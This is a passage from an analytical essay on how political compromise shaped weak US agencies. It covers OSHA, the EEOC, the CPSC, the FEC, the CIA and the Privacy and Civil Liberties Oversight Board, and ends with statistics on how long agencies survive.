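Critics of OSHA have treated the split as a main cause of the agency's disappointing record. The administrative law scholars Kenneth Culp Davis and Richard Pierce, whom Mintz quotes, listed strict separation between agencies among the most powerful ways for opponents to weaken a regulatory program. The Center for Progressive Reform, which wants stronger enforcement, asks Congress in *The Next OSHA* to abolish split enforcement.

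Mintz agrees that the commission has blocked important OSHA initiatives. But he doubts that keeping the judging inside the department would have helped much. An independent administrative law judge would still have held the hearing, and the Secretary would have decided the appeal with limited freedom to consult OSHA's staff. He also points out that, as of 1998, people who wanted a stricter OSHA had made no significant effort to end the split.

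The Mine Act supports him on the main point. Supporters of strong enforcement had the votes to pass the bill without a review commission but included one anyway, so a legislature can create a separate judge without anyone trying to cripple the regulator. The comparison has limits, because there are few mines, they are dangerous enough to justify frequent inspections, and the 1977 Senate had a larger majority for a strong law.

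Legislators can assess a demand for separation on its merits, as Congress did when it reconsidered who should judge penalties for breaking air safety rules. The House committee quoted a warning that people facing enforcement have "an economic interest" in the most cumbersome procedures possible. It found no evidence that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had judged cases unfairly, and left most of them with that agency.

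But the FAA also employs the air traffic controllers. If a pilot and a controller blamed each other for an incident, the agency would be deciding whether its own employee was at fault and might expose itself to a lawsuit. In 1992 Congress therefore gave penalty cases against pilots and flight engineers to the independent National Transportation Safety Board, and added mechanics for consistency. Congress also required the board to follow the FAA's validly adopted interpretations of the law unless they were arbitrary or unlawful.

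Adopting two of the Mine Act's rules would remove the worst effects of OSHA's split without abolishing the commission. Employers would have to correct a hazard while contesting a citation, and the commission would take up a case only if two commissioners voted to do so. An employer who objected to losing the savings from delay could not easily argue that the change made the hearing unfair.

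## Missing powers and slow procedures: the EEOC, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and OSHA's rule-making

A separate review commission affects a regulator only after the regulator has written a rule and caught somebody breaking it. Opponents can also weaken an agency earlier by persuading Congress to withhold a power it needs, as happened with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in 1964. Or they can ask for so many steps before the agency uses a power that it seldom completes them, which is the usual complaint about OSHA's standards and about the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

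### A commission that could not give orders

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers, unions and employment agencies to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handles complaints under it. Civil rights groups already had a model for such an agency. Since the mid-1940s they had persuaded a number of states to set up commissions with sole power to enforce state discrimination laws.

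Title VII started out close to that model. In July 1963 a House committee approved an employment bill with a board that could issue corrective orders, which officials could ask a court to enforce. A Judiciary subcommittee then added the bill's main provisions to President Kennedy's civil rights bill. *The Civil Rights Act of 1964* (Downing, 1965), a history written for members of Congress, recounts how Congress weakened the enforcement powers. In November the full Judiciary Committee replaced the power to issue orders with a power for the commission to sue employers. In February 1964 the House required the commission to try persuasion before suing. In June the Senate took away the power to sue, so only the worker could take an employer to court, except that the Attorney General could sue over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination.

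The House committee was trying to keep Republican votes. According to *Delivering on a Dream*, a history of the Act in the House, Kennedy met the House leaders to negotiate a compromise, while the Republican William McCulloch collected suggestions from a bloc of liberal Republicans led by John Lindsay of New York. The compromise trimmed many of the subcommittee's provisions. The committee dropped the commission's power to issue orders at the same stage, so probably as part of the same bargain, although Lindsay's bloc wanted a civil rights law.

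Southern Democrats were filibustering in the Senate, and stopping them then required two-thirds of the senators voting. That made the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen of Illinois, pivotal. After at least five conferences in his office with senators of all opinions and Justice Department lawyers, Dirksen offered a substitute for the whole bill on May 26. On June 10 the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end debate, four votes more than needed.

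Dirksen told the Senate that he wanted a workable law with proper regard for what the states had already done about equal employment, and that he hoped it would attract enough votes to end the debate. Respect for the states explains why the Senate changed the bill to make workers in states with their own discrimination laws give the state 60 days to act before going to the commission. It does not explain why the commission could not sue after the 60 days ran out. The Senate's removal of that power better fits an objection opponents raised in the debates, that Title VII gave the federal government undue power to prosecute businessmen.

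A Black machinist turned away by a factory in 1966 could complain to the EEOC. The agency could investigate and, if it believed him, ask the factory to change its practices. It could not publicize these talks unless the parties agreed. If the factory still refused after 30 days, the machinist could find a lawyer and sue. The EEOC itself could go to court only when an employer disobeyed an order that a judge had already issued.

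The EEOC opened in July 1965 with nearly 1,000 complaints already waiting. By the middle of 1969 it had received more than 54,000 and had finished investigating fewer than half of them. Even its supporters called it a "poor enfeebled thing".

### The lawsuits that followed

These cuts left workers' own right to sue intact, and it proved valuable. Few workers could afford such a case, but Title VII lets a judge order the losing employer to pay the winner's lawyer. Without that rule, a worker who had lost $3,000 in wages and had to spend $5,000 on the case would lose money even if he won. With it, a lawyer or civil rights organization that expects to win can take the case without charging him.

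Outside pressure and private lawsuits helped enforce the ban on sex discrimination despite the commission's reluctance. According to *How "Sex" Got Into Title VII*, commission officials regarded the ban as a "fluke" and tried to ignore it, even though a third of the complaints in the first year concerned sex. Their apathy helped bring about the National Organization for Women, which pressed the commission to enforce the law and found lawyers for women who wanted to sue. Federal courts then struck down state "protective" laws, which restricted the jobs and hours women could work.

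The lawsuits also gave the commission's advice legal weight. In 1966 it published non-binding guidelines on the tests that employers give to applicants. Black employees of Duke Power then sued over a requirement that they pass tests or hold a high school diploma to get better jobs. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court gave the guidelines "great deference". It held that a test that excludes Black workers and has nothing to do with the job can break the law even if the company did not mean to discriminate. The Senate had added a clause requiring a judge to find an intentional violation before ordering a remedy, so employers had some reason to think that Congress had protected them from such a ruling. In 1972 Congress let the commission sue employers itself, though it still could not issue binding orders.

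Dirksen and the Republicans who voted with him mostly seem to have wanted no new federal prosecutor for business, and the compromise largely gave them that for eight years. If they also expected weak enforcement, they miscalculated. A dissertation project's summary in Grantome, a database of research grants, describes Title VII as "aggressively enforced" despite a weak agency, but that was the project's starting point rather than its finding.

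Supporters of a strong commission might have overlooked one advantage of private lawsuits. A president can appoint commissioners with no interest in the work, but he cannot stop thousands of private plaintiffs from suing. In Moe's terms, the compromise gave the law some protection from political uncertainty, although the people who demanded it did not intend this.

The lawsuits did not close the gap completely. A worker can sue only if he knows or suspects why the factory turned him away, and most rejected applicants never learn the reason. An agency that could inspect hiring records and issue orders would not have had to wait for him. A commission with the original powers might also have done all that the lawsuits did, and sooner. The EEOC's history shows that a missing power need not cripple a law if Congress lets others enforce it and ensures that their lawyers are paid.

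### Outsiders who drafted the standards

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) did get strong powers. It can set binding standards for household products, ban a product that no standard would make safe enough, and ask a court to seize one that is imminently dangerous. The problem was the procedures that the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) required before the commission could use these powers.

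If the commission decided that space heaters needed a standard, it had to publish a notice giving anyone 30 days to submit an existing standard or offer to write a new one. Unless it proposed an existing standard, it had to accept at least one offer from a competent bidder, who then normally had until 150 days after the notice to finish. In the meantime the commission could not draft its own standard unless the bidders were making poor progress. Congress did allow it to work on a parallel draft if the only bidder was a company that made or sold heaters, which suggests that Congress saw the risk in letting a company write the standard for its own products.

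The Consumer Product Safety Commission had 210 days from the notice to propose a rule or drop the subject, and another 60 to issue the rule, or nine months in all. It could extend each deadline for good cause.

Before issuing a rule, the commission had to make findings on the risk, the number of products affected, the public's need for them, and the rule's probable effect on their cost and usefulness. It also had to consider ways of reaching the same goal with less disruption to competition and manufacturing. Any company hurt by the rule could challenge it in an appeals court, which could uphold it only if "substantial evidence" supported the findings. The commission therefore had to defend each finding behind a standard that someone else had drafted.

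Congress also restricted what the commission could tell the public. Before issuing a warning that would let people identify a product's manufacturer, the commission normally had to send the manufacturer a summary 30 days ahead and let it comment. It also had to take reasonable steps to ensure the information was accurate and fair, and to publish a retraction if it turned out to be wrong. If shops were selling 10,000 of a faulty heater each week, about 43,000 more would be sold during the 30 days. The commission could shorten the wait if public health and safety required it, and the notice rule did not apply to a product it was already asking a court to seize. The rule had a fair purpose, since a false warning can ruin a small manufacturer, but it also had an obvious appeal to industry.

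The statute does not show who asked for these provisions. The required findings closely resemble the "objective" assessments on Moe's list of opponents' demands. Outside drafting is harder to classify, because the engineers who know how heaters fail mostly work for the companies that make them, and a new agency would have had few of its own. Consumer groups could also bid, and the commission could pay part of a bidder's costs. But bidders had to come forward within a month of the notice, which favored those that already had engineers and a test laboratory.

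Supporters won protections of their own. The president could remove the five commissioners only for cause. If the commission rejected a consumer's petition for a rule, the consumer could ask a court to make it start work on one. This applied only to petitions filed more than three years after the law passed. In a passage quoted by Wikisum, Moe concluded that the commission's structure was "a means of political attack and defense".

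In August 1981 Congress told the commission to rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing a mandatory one whenever the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies were likely to comply with it substantially. The U.S. Code (2015) also lists the repeal of the section on petitions, which took away consumers' right to make the commission act. Outside bidders drafted binding rules under the 1972 law, but since 1981 a trade association has been able to prevent a binding rule by writing an adequate voluntary standard.

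Congress made these changes in that year's budget reconciliation law, which senators could not filibuster. Moe expected an agency's original structure to last because a bill to change it can be blocked at so many points. Reconciliation removes one of the most important of them, and in 1981 the new president, Ronald Reagan, wanted less regulation and was happy to sign.

A scandal later moved policy the other way. Companies recalled many toys and other children's products in 2007, and the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* attributes Congress's renewed interest in the commission to public alarm about them. Congress passed major amendments the next year. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) still described the commission as usually having to defer to voluntary standards, drafted mainly by private industry.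 The 1981 rule stayed in place despite the kind of public anger that, in Moe's account, should make a weak agency easier to fix.

### What OSHA has to do to write a health standard

OSHA writes its own standards, but very slowly. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) describes the process OSHA would follow to lower, for example, the legal limit on a solvent that damages workers' livers.

A team of about five people announces the project and meets employers and unions. It then has to show that workers face a significant risk under the current limit, that every industry using the solvent is technically able to meet a lower one, and that each of those industries can afford to do so and stay competitive. Much of this information is inside factories, and the team can generally visit only those whose owners agree. Preparing a questionnaire to survey an industry and getting the White House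 budget office to approve it takes at least a year.

If the standard would have a significant effect on many small firms, the team must also consult a panel of them, which takes about eight months. The draft then goes to the budget office, and OSHA publishes it for comment. An administrative law judge presides at the public hearing, where the parties may cross-examine each other's witnesses. The staff then work through the comments, revise the text and send it to the budget office again. Once OSHA publishes the final standard, anyone it hurts has 60 days to challenge it in court.

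Only some of these requirements go back to the bargain of 1970:

| Requirement | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| Public comment, and a hearing if anyone asks for one | The 1970 Act |
| Court review for "substantial evidence" | The 1970 Act |
| Proof of a significant risk | The Supreme Court's reading of the Act in 1980 |
| Proof of feasibility, industry by industry | Court decisions on the Act |
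| Analysis of the effect on small businesses | A 1980 statute |
| Small business panels | A 1996 statute |
| Estimates of costs and benefits, and budget office review | Presidential orders |
| Outside review of the science behind the costliest rules | Budget office guidelines |

Courts review most federal rules only to decide whether they are "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means whether the agency has explained itself sensibly. But the Act requires OSHA's standards to be supported by "substantial evidence in the record considered as a whole". Courts normally apply that test to trial-like proceedings, which leave a transcript they can check. OSHA's procedure is closer to a public consultation, and its record consists of studies, letters and testimony, often about questions that scientists have not settled.

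Judges who heard the first challenges to OSHA's standards traced this odd pairing to the 1970 conference committee. The House bill, which business had backed, combined the stricter test with formal hearings, while the Senate bill used the informal procedure. The conferees kept the House's test and the Senate's procedure, a combination that nobody seems to have planned.

The test has had large effects. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a limit on benzene because OSHA had not shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk, and OSHA took seven more years to issue a new one. In 1989 OSHA tried to go faster by setting limits for more than 400 air contaminants in one rule, which took only 15 months. An appeals court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately, and Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision had discouraged them from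 trying anything similar.

### Eight years for a standard

GAO studied the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. On average they took 93 months, nearly eight years, from the first public notice to the final rule. The slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years. The limit on methylene chloride, a common solvent, took just over ten years, about half of that time before OSHA published a proposal. At a Senate hearing on the study, GAO's Revae Moran said that a quarter of OSHA's standards had taken ten years or more, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

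| Decade | Standards finished | Average months from start to finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980s | 24 | 70 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 |

The growing list of steps can't be the whole explanation, because the 2000s were not the slowest decade in GAO's data. That is partly because GAO could time only finished standards, which left out silica dust and beryllium. OSHA started work on those in 1997 and 2000 and finished in 2016 and 2017, after about 19 and 17 years. In 2011 petitioners asked for an emergency standard on heat, and OSHA published a proposal for an ordinary one in August 2024.

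Deadlines seem to speed up rule-making. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average. By my arithmetic, the other 49 took about 100 months. Deadlines surely don't explain all of the difference, since at least three of the nine were also exempt from some of the usual steps, and Congress may prefer to set deadlines for problems it thinks OSHA can solve. Still, this is some evidence that unions were right to fight for deadlines in 1970.

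OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once and lasts six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of them at least in part. One of the five was a 1983 limit on asbestos. OSHA expected its six months in force to prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court thought the projection too uncertain. OSHA did not issue a permanent standard until June 1986. If the projection was right and the danger stayed constant, the delay led to roughly 400 eventual deaths. OSHA issued no more emergency standards until 2021, during the pandemic.

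MSHA, the mine safety agency in the same department, has a similar emergency power and also has to show a grave danger. It issued five emergency standards between 1987 and GAO's report, and nobody challenged any of them in court. Courts review mine safety standards under the easier test, which probably accounts for some of this. MSHA also regulates a single industry and has to inspect every mine regularly, so it knows much more than OSHA does about the workplaces it writes rules for.

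### How much of the delay did Congress design?

Several causes of OSHA's delays are unrelated to the Act. Officials told GAO that assistant secretaries stay about three years and tend to change the agency's priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 of its standards staff on a rule about repetitive strain and other ergonomic injuries, and other projects stalled. It finished the rule in November 2000, and Congress canceled it a few months later. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* reported that Moran could not explain the delay in the scaffold standard. She said nobody had documented the effect of shifting priorities.

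Researchers disagree about what caused OSHA's problems. Viscusi, in *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation* (1986), blamed ineptly designed early standards and ineffective enforcement. The Center for Progressive Reform blamed thirty years of attacks by business, conservative think tanks and members of Congress. Shapiro and McGarity, in *Reorienting OSHA* (1989), acknowledged poor management but thought the main problem was the constraints others had imposed on the agency. One was the placement of NIOSH's scientists in another department, which resulted more from rivalry between departments than from business pressure, and the two agencies have coordinated badly.

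By one count, OSHA had completed only 24 rules on specific substances in 17 years. A body of industrial hygienists had meanwhile recommended limits for about 300 chemicals on which OSHA had a laxer limit or none. At OSHA's rate, catching up would have taken more than 200 years. Other agencies were slow too, and none had regulated more than three controversial chemicals in a year. But OSHA took about 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, according to EHS Today. The budget office reviews EPA's rules too, so its review cannot account for the gap. EPA did have a clear advantage in its air pollution work, because Congress had listed 187 pollutants for it to control and set deadlines.

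The court test is the most likely example of a weakness that Congress built into OSHA's rule-making, because opponents wanted it and officials blame it for extra years of research. Presidents, judges and other Congresses added the later steps. Those steps fit Moe's prediction that opponents and presidents will keep adding structure after an agency is created, but they did not come from the compromise of 1970.

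Shapiro and McGarity also explain why slow procedures hurt OSHA more than they would hurt some other regulators. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so it loses sales with each month of delay and has a strong reason to hand over its data. A factory can keep using a solvent until OSHA finishes a rule, so it gains from delay, as does an employer who contests a citation. By choosing whether companies need permission before they act, a legislature also decides who benefits from any delay added later.

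## Tied votes and rival agencies: the Federal Election Commission, the CIA and the privacy board

An agency with strong powers and quick procedures still does nothing if its leaders cannot agree to use them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance laws, often fails to act because its members split evenly. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a different problem in 1947, when the military services and other departments kept intelligence work that it might have taken over. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small civilian body that checks secret surveillance programs, has suffered from empty seats and its dependence on the government it oversees.

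### Six seats and four votes

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The president nominates its six commissioners and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. As Garrett explains in *Federal Election Commission* (2023), at least four commissioners must agree before the commission can enforce the law, write a rule or give a candidate a formal opinion.

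With all six seats filled, four votes is only an ordinary majority. Ties happen because the number of seats is even and the party limit keeps either party from supplying the fourth vote alone. Four votes are still required when seats are empty, so every vacancy makes a decision harder to reach.

For example, a complaint might accuse a Senate candidate of directing the advertising of a super PAC, a group that may raise unlimited money but may not take orders from a candidate. The commission's lawyers recommend an investigation. Three Democrats vote for it and three Republicans vote against it. There is no investigation, the commission normally closes the file, and the next candidate still doesn't know whether the arrangement was legal. Other tallies come out like this:

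| Commissioners in office | For investigating | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | Investigation opens |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | No investigation |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | No investigation, despite a majority in favor |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | No investigation, despite three votes out of four |
| 3 | – | – | No quorum, so no vote |

The rule blocks more cases when commissioners rarely break with their party. If three commissioners favor an investigation and each of the other three has an independent 30 percent chance of joining them, at least one will do so about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). If each has a 5 percent chance, that drops to about 14 percent.

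Something like this seems to have happened. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, resigned in 2017 and published a report that year called *Dysfunction and Deadlock*. By her count, commissioners deadlocked on about 3 percent of substantive enforcement votes in 2006 and about 30 percent in 2016. Civil penalties fell from about $5.5 million to under $600,000. Ravel was a party to these disputes, and even on her figures most votes in 2016 produced a decision. Congress did not change the number of seats or the voting rule in those ten years, so the design cannot explain the increase unless the commissioners also behaved differently.

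A person whose complaint fails on a tied vote can sue, and the judge then examines the reasons of the commissioners who voted no. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that judges cannot review a dismissal that rests on those commissioners' discretion about which cases to pursue. Three commissioners can therefore end a case for good by citing that discretion as their reason.

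### Is the deadlock deliberate?

Critics say politicians built the FEC to deadlock because it regulates politicians. The original appointment system gives this some support. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate each chose two of the six commissioners, so Congress picked most of the people who would regulate its own members' campaigns. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1976. When the Senate filled all the seats in December 2020, Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer, told NPR (2020) that the commission would resolve cases again, but that most would probably end in "partisan deadlocks".

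Bradley Smith, a Republican former chairman, defended the commission's structure in *Feckless* (2020). An election regulator with a partisan majority could investigate the other party's candidates in the weeks before a vote, and the announcement alone might make a candidate lose. Congress had good reason to worry about this in 1974, since Nixon's White House had tried to use the tax authorities against its enemies.

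Smith's argument justifies the party limit, but the commission can be fair without every tie ending in inaction. Congress could keep the six seats and let the lawyers' recommendation to investigate take effect unless four commissioners voted against it, while still requiring four votes for a penalty. Neither party could then punish the other or block an investigation on its own. The For the People Act, which passed the House in 2019 and 2021 but not the Senate, would have given the lawyers a similar power, but it would also have cut the commission to five seats. Republicans who distrust the commission's lawyers have an obvious reason to object to any such change.

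The rule also affects questions that have little to do with partisan abuse. In April 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked whether she could spend campaign money on childcare while she voted and attended committee hearings. An official told her the commission could not issue advisory opinions until it had a quorum, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026).

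The FEC is weak by design in the sense that Congress accepted some tied votes to get a regulator that neither party could control. The drafters may not have wanted ties, but an even split between two parties predictably produces some.

### An election year without a quorum

Unlike members of OSHA's review commission, FEC commissioners may stay in office after their terms end until someone replaces them. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat whose term expired in 2007, was still serving in 2025. This rule keeps seats filled when nominations are slow, but it doesn't help if commissioners resign or the president fires them.

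Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned in January 2025 to work for Vice President Vance, and President Trump removed Weintraub a few weeks later. Allen Dickerson, another Republican, resigned at the end of April, which left the commission with three members, too few for a quorum. Trey Trainor, also a Republican, resigned that October, leaving two Democrats. If Weintraub had stayed, the Republican resignations would still have ended the quorum, but not until Trainor left, about five months later.

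In the twelve months before the quorum lapsed, the commission closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Since then it has not voted to resolve any cases. CBS News found that the backlog had grown from 154 cases to 307 in a year. Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but by October the Senate had not held a hearing on either. By early December the commission had gone 19 months without a quorum, according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). The three earlier gaps, in 2008, 2019–20 and 2020, each lasted less than a year.

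Staff still accept complaints and publish campaign finance reports, and disclosure is a large part of the agency's job. But a delay in enforcement can become permanent. The government has five years to seek civil penalties in court, and 95 of the waiting cases were approaching that limit, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays British and American press reports.

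The complaints concern both parties. One accuses Trump of illegally controlling a super PAC that supports him, and the group denies any impropriety. Another, filed by a conservative organization against Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez over her campaign spending, has stalled. The president who nominates commissioners and the senators who confirm them have little personal reason to fill the seats quickly, because a working FEC could investigate their campaigns or those of their allies.

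### What the other departments kept from the CIA

The FEC has no serious rival in civil enforcement of campaign finance law, but a new security agency usually enters a field that older departments already occupy. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Flawed by Design* (1999) that those departments are responsible for much of the new agency's weakness. She studied the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) and the National Security Council, where the president meets his main security advisers.

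Moe's theory starts with interest groups, such as the unions and employers who fought over OSHA. Zegart thought the theory fits domestic regulators but not security agencies. No industry pays fines to the CIA, and much of its work is secret, so outside groups have neither the incentive nor the information to fight over its design. Legislators win few votes by working on the subject and mostly leave it to the executive branch.

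But other departments care a great deal. A central intelligence agency needs reports from the Navy, the Army and the State Department, and any authority it gets over intelligence may come at their expense, whereas a workplace safety agency can do much of its work without them. In Zegart's account, the main contest is therefore between the president, who wants agencies that serve him as a whole, and departments that want to protect their own work. The president usually has the advantage, but he has limited time and political support for any one fight.

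In January 1946 President Truman set up a small Central Intelligence Group by directive. It had no budget of its own and borrowed its staff from the State, War and Navy Departments, so the departments it was supposed to coordinate could leave it short of people. Its directors soon wanted a statute to establish it.

Congress created the CIA in 1947, as a small part of the National Security Act. Truman's priority was to unify the armed services, which the Navy had resisted for years. His aides shortened the section on the CIA because a detailed charter might have started another fight and endangered the bill. The Act required the CIA to "correlate and evaluate" intelligence and to advise the National Security Council on coordinating it. The departments kept their own intelligence work, and the CIA's director got no power to command their offices or control their budgets.

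This resembles Moe's political compromise, except that the opponents' leverage came from Truman's need for the services' cooperation on his military reform, not from the sixtieth Senate vote. He gave up a strong central intelligence agency to get that cooperation. Zegart argues that the CIA struggled for decades to coordinate intelligence because the services had succeeded in protecting their own intelligence offices.

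The same statute let the CIA perform "such other functions and duties" related to intelligence as the National Security Council might direct. Within a year the council had used this clause to authorize secret operations abroad. The CIA therefore became powerful in covert action, which the statute did not mention, while its authority over the other intelligence offices stayed weak. The vague clause helped the president because it let him expand the agency's work without returning to Congress.

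The National Security Council developed in a similar way. The Navy's allies had promoted it partly as a check on the president, but later presidents built up its staff and used it for their own purposes. They could not expand the CIA's authority over military intelligence in the same way, because that would have taken authority away from the Defense Department.

Historians have given reasons for the 1947 design that are unrelated to protecting territory. Rhodri Jeffreys-Jones, whose *The CIA and American Democracy* appeared ten years before Zegart's book, stressed that Congress openly debated the agency and gave it democratic approval. Members of Congress were particularly concerned that it could become a secret police. In 1945 newspapers had attacked a plan for a peacetime spy agency as an American Gestapo, and Representative Clarence Brown of Ohio raised the same fear at the 1947 hearings.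 Congress responded by denying the CIA police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers. This made the agency weaker at home, but supporters of the restriction could sincerely call it a protection for citizens.

There was also a practical case for leaving intelligence offices in the departments. An admiral who needs to know tonight where a submarine is should not have to ask another agency to make it a priority. If one central office misjudges a threat, nobody else may have the evidence to correct it. Zegart explains persuasively why the departments fought and how Truman gave way, but calling the result a flaw assumes that strong coordination would have been worth these risks.

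The conflict continued after 1947. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the intelligence agencies, which the CIA had never managed to do. The Defense Department's allies in the House won a clause protecting the authority of department heads over their own agencies. The law that contained this compromise, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, also created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

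### A watchdog that can only report

The board's job is to see that the government protects privacy and civil liberties while it fights terrorism. It was originally part of the Executive Office of the President. Its members worked under the president's general supervision and he could dismiss them at will, according to the Brennan Center's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), which eleven members of Congress filed in support of two board members Trump had fired. In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first report, and the only Democratic member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest.

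Congress rebuilt the board that August as an independent agency with five members, whom the Senate must confirm. They serve six-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The old members left in January 2008, and the new board had no members for four and a half years, until the Senate confirmed four in August 2012. The Senate confirmed the chairman, David Medine, in May 2013.

A month after Medine's confirmation, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The board could read classified files about the program and question officials. In January 2014 it reported that the program lacked a sound legal basis, and in 2015 Congress ended bulk collection. In their brief, the members of Congress called the report instrumental in that decision. They had an interest in praising the board, and the leaks had already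 created heavy pressure for reform. Still, the report gave legislators without access to the files an informed opinion from outside the agency running the program.

The board cannot order an agency to stop a program or penalize anyone. It depends on Congress, the president or the public to act on what it finds, and its reports affect policy most when a surveillance law is about to expire. From early 2017 until October 2018 it again lacked a quorum.

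On January 21, 2025, the White House emailed the privacy board's Democratic members to ask for their resignations within two days, and Trump fired those who refused. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports this about two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. Sharon Bradford Franklin also lost her seat, days before her term would have ended, which left the Republican Beth Williams as the only member.

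The board still produces work. In April 2026, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702, a major surveillance power, the board's staff published a report on the program. It found that FBI searches for information on Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025 and put compliance with the newest search rules at 98.5 percent, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which argued for renewal. The staff may well be right, but skeptical legislators would have had more reason to believe the findings if a board with members from both parties had been able to question them and publish a dissent.

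### Who can fire a commissioner now

LeBlanc and Felten sued and won in May 2025. On July 1, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The panel found that nothing in the board's statute explicitly restricts the president's power to remove members. Courts have sometimes inferred such protection, but only for bodies that judge cases, and the privacy board only analyzes and advises.

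The fired members reply that Congress showed in 2007 that it meant to protect them from removal, because it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a clause from the old statute. Their lawyer made that argument to a D.C. Circuit panel in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). The Justice Department finds it implausible that Congress would have rewritten the statute so thoroughly and left out the protection if it wanted one. Even if the fired members are right, Congress drafted the statute badly, because its failure to state the protection has left them arguing in court for almost two years over what Congress meant.

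Explicit protection might not have saved them either, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire at will anyone who exercises executive power. But the majority contrasted that power with the "investigative and informative" kind that helps Congress legislate, and said Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. A board that only reports fits that description better than a regulator that fines companies.

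Congress could probably protect such a board more securely if it belonged to the legislative branch. But the members of Congress who defended the privacy board said that being in the executive branch gives it access to intelligence that most legislators cannot see. A new body for overseeing secret work, including any state AGI project, would face the same choice between secure independence and easy access to files. Congress could try to give the body a legal right of access, but the agencies holding the files would still control them day to day.

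For commissions that do exercise executive power, the ruling makes a party limit much less useful. A rule that no more than three of five members may belong to one party restricts whom the president can appoint, but it does not stop him from firing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. The effect then depends on how many votes the commission needs to act.

When an agency can act by ordinary majority, members from the president's party can run it without the other party. The Federal Communications Commission has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In the autumn of 2026 it had two Republicans and one Democrat, Anna Gomez, and Trump had nominated a third Republican. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, worried that Trump might then fire Gomez. He argued that the law forbids an all-Republican commission and that its actions would be void (Keith 2026, *Wyden*).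 No court has settled the question.

Firing the minority members can shut down a commission that needs votes from both parties. The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems and helps states run elections, has four seats, at most two per party, and needs three votes to act. Ten days after the *Slaughter* ruling, Trump fired its two Democrats, and the remaining Republican also left. A White House official said the ruling gave the president authority for the firings, according to KBIA's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). The commission had no members left four months before the midterm elections.

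A supermajority rule therefore still prevents a president from using a commission against the other party, but it can't make him keep the commission running. Congress could reduce that danger by letting staff decisions take effect when there is no quorum, much as a mine safety judge's decision becomes final if the commissioners do not take up the case. That might not be secure either, because the agency's leaders would have appointed the staff making those decisions, and the Congressional Research Service points out that *Slaughter* left open whether a president can directly fire such officials.

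## How far weak design explains weak performance

OSHA's opponents helped shape its structure, and OSHA later disappointed the people who had fought for it, but this does not prove that the structure caused the disappointment. To show that, researchers would have to compare agencies with different designs and check whether the badly designed ones did worse because of their design. Political scientists have measured the designs fairly well, but they know much less about results, because nobody has a common scale for scoring a safety inspectorate, an election commission and a spy agency.

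### What the statistical tests measure

Moe's argument depends on structures lasting, since a cumbersome procedure would do opponents little good if the next Congress could easily delete it. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) checked this by recording the structure of 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and how long each original organization survived. By the end of 1997 the government had closed or substantially reorganized 250 of them, or 59 percent.

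He then estimated how each feature affected an agency's lifetime, using a model of the form

ln(T) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error,

where T is the lifetime in years and each x is 1 if the agency has a feature and 0 if it doesn't. A feature with coefficient b multiplies the expected lifetime by eᵇ. The multipliers below are my arithmetic from his coefficients.

| Feature | Coefficient | Lifetime multiplied by |
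| --- | --- | --- |
| Created by statute, not by executive action | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Limit on members from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Exempt from the White House's normal budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |

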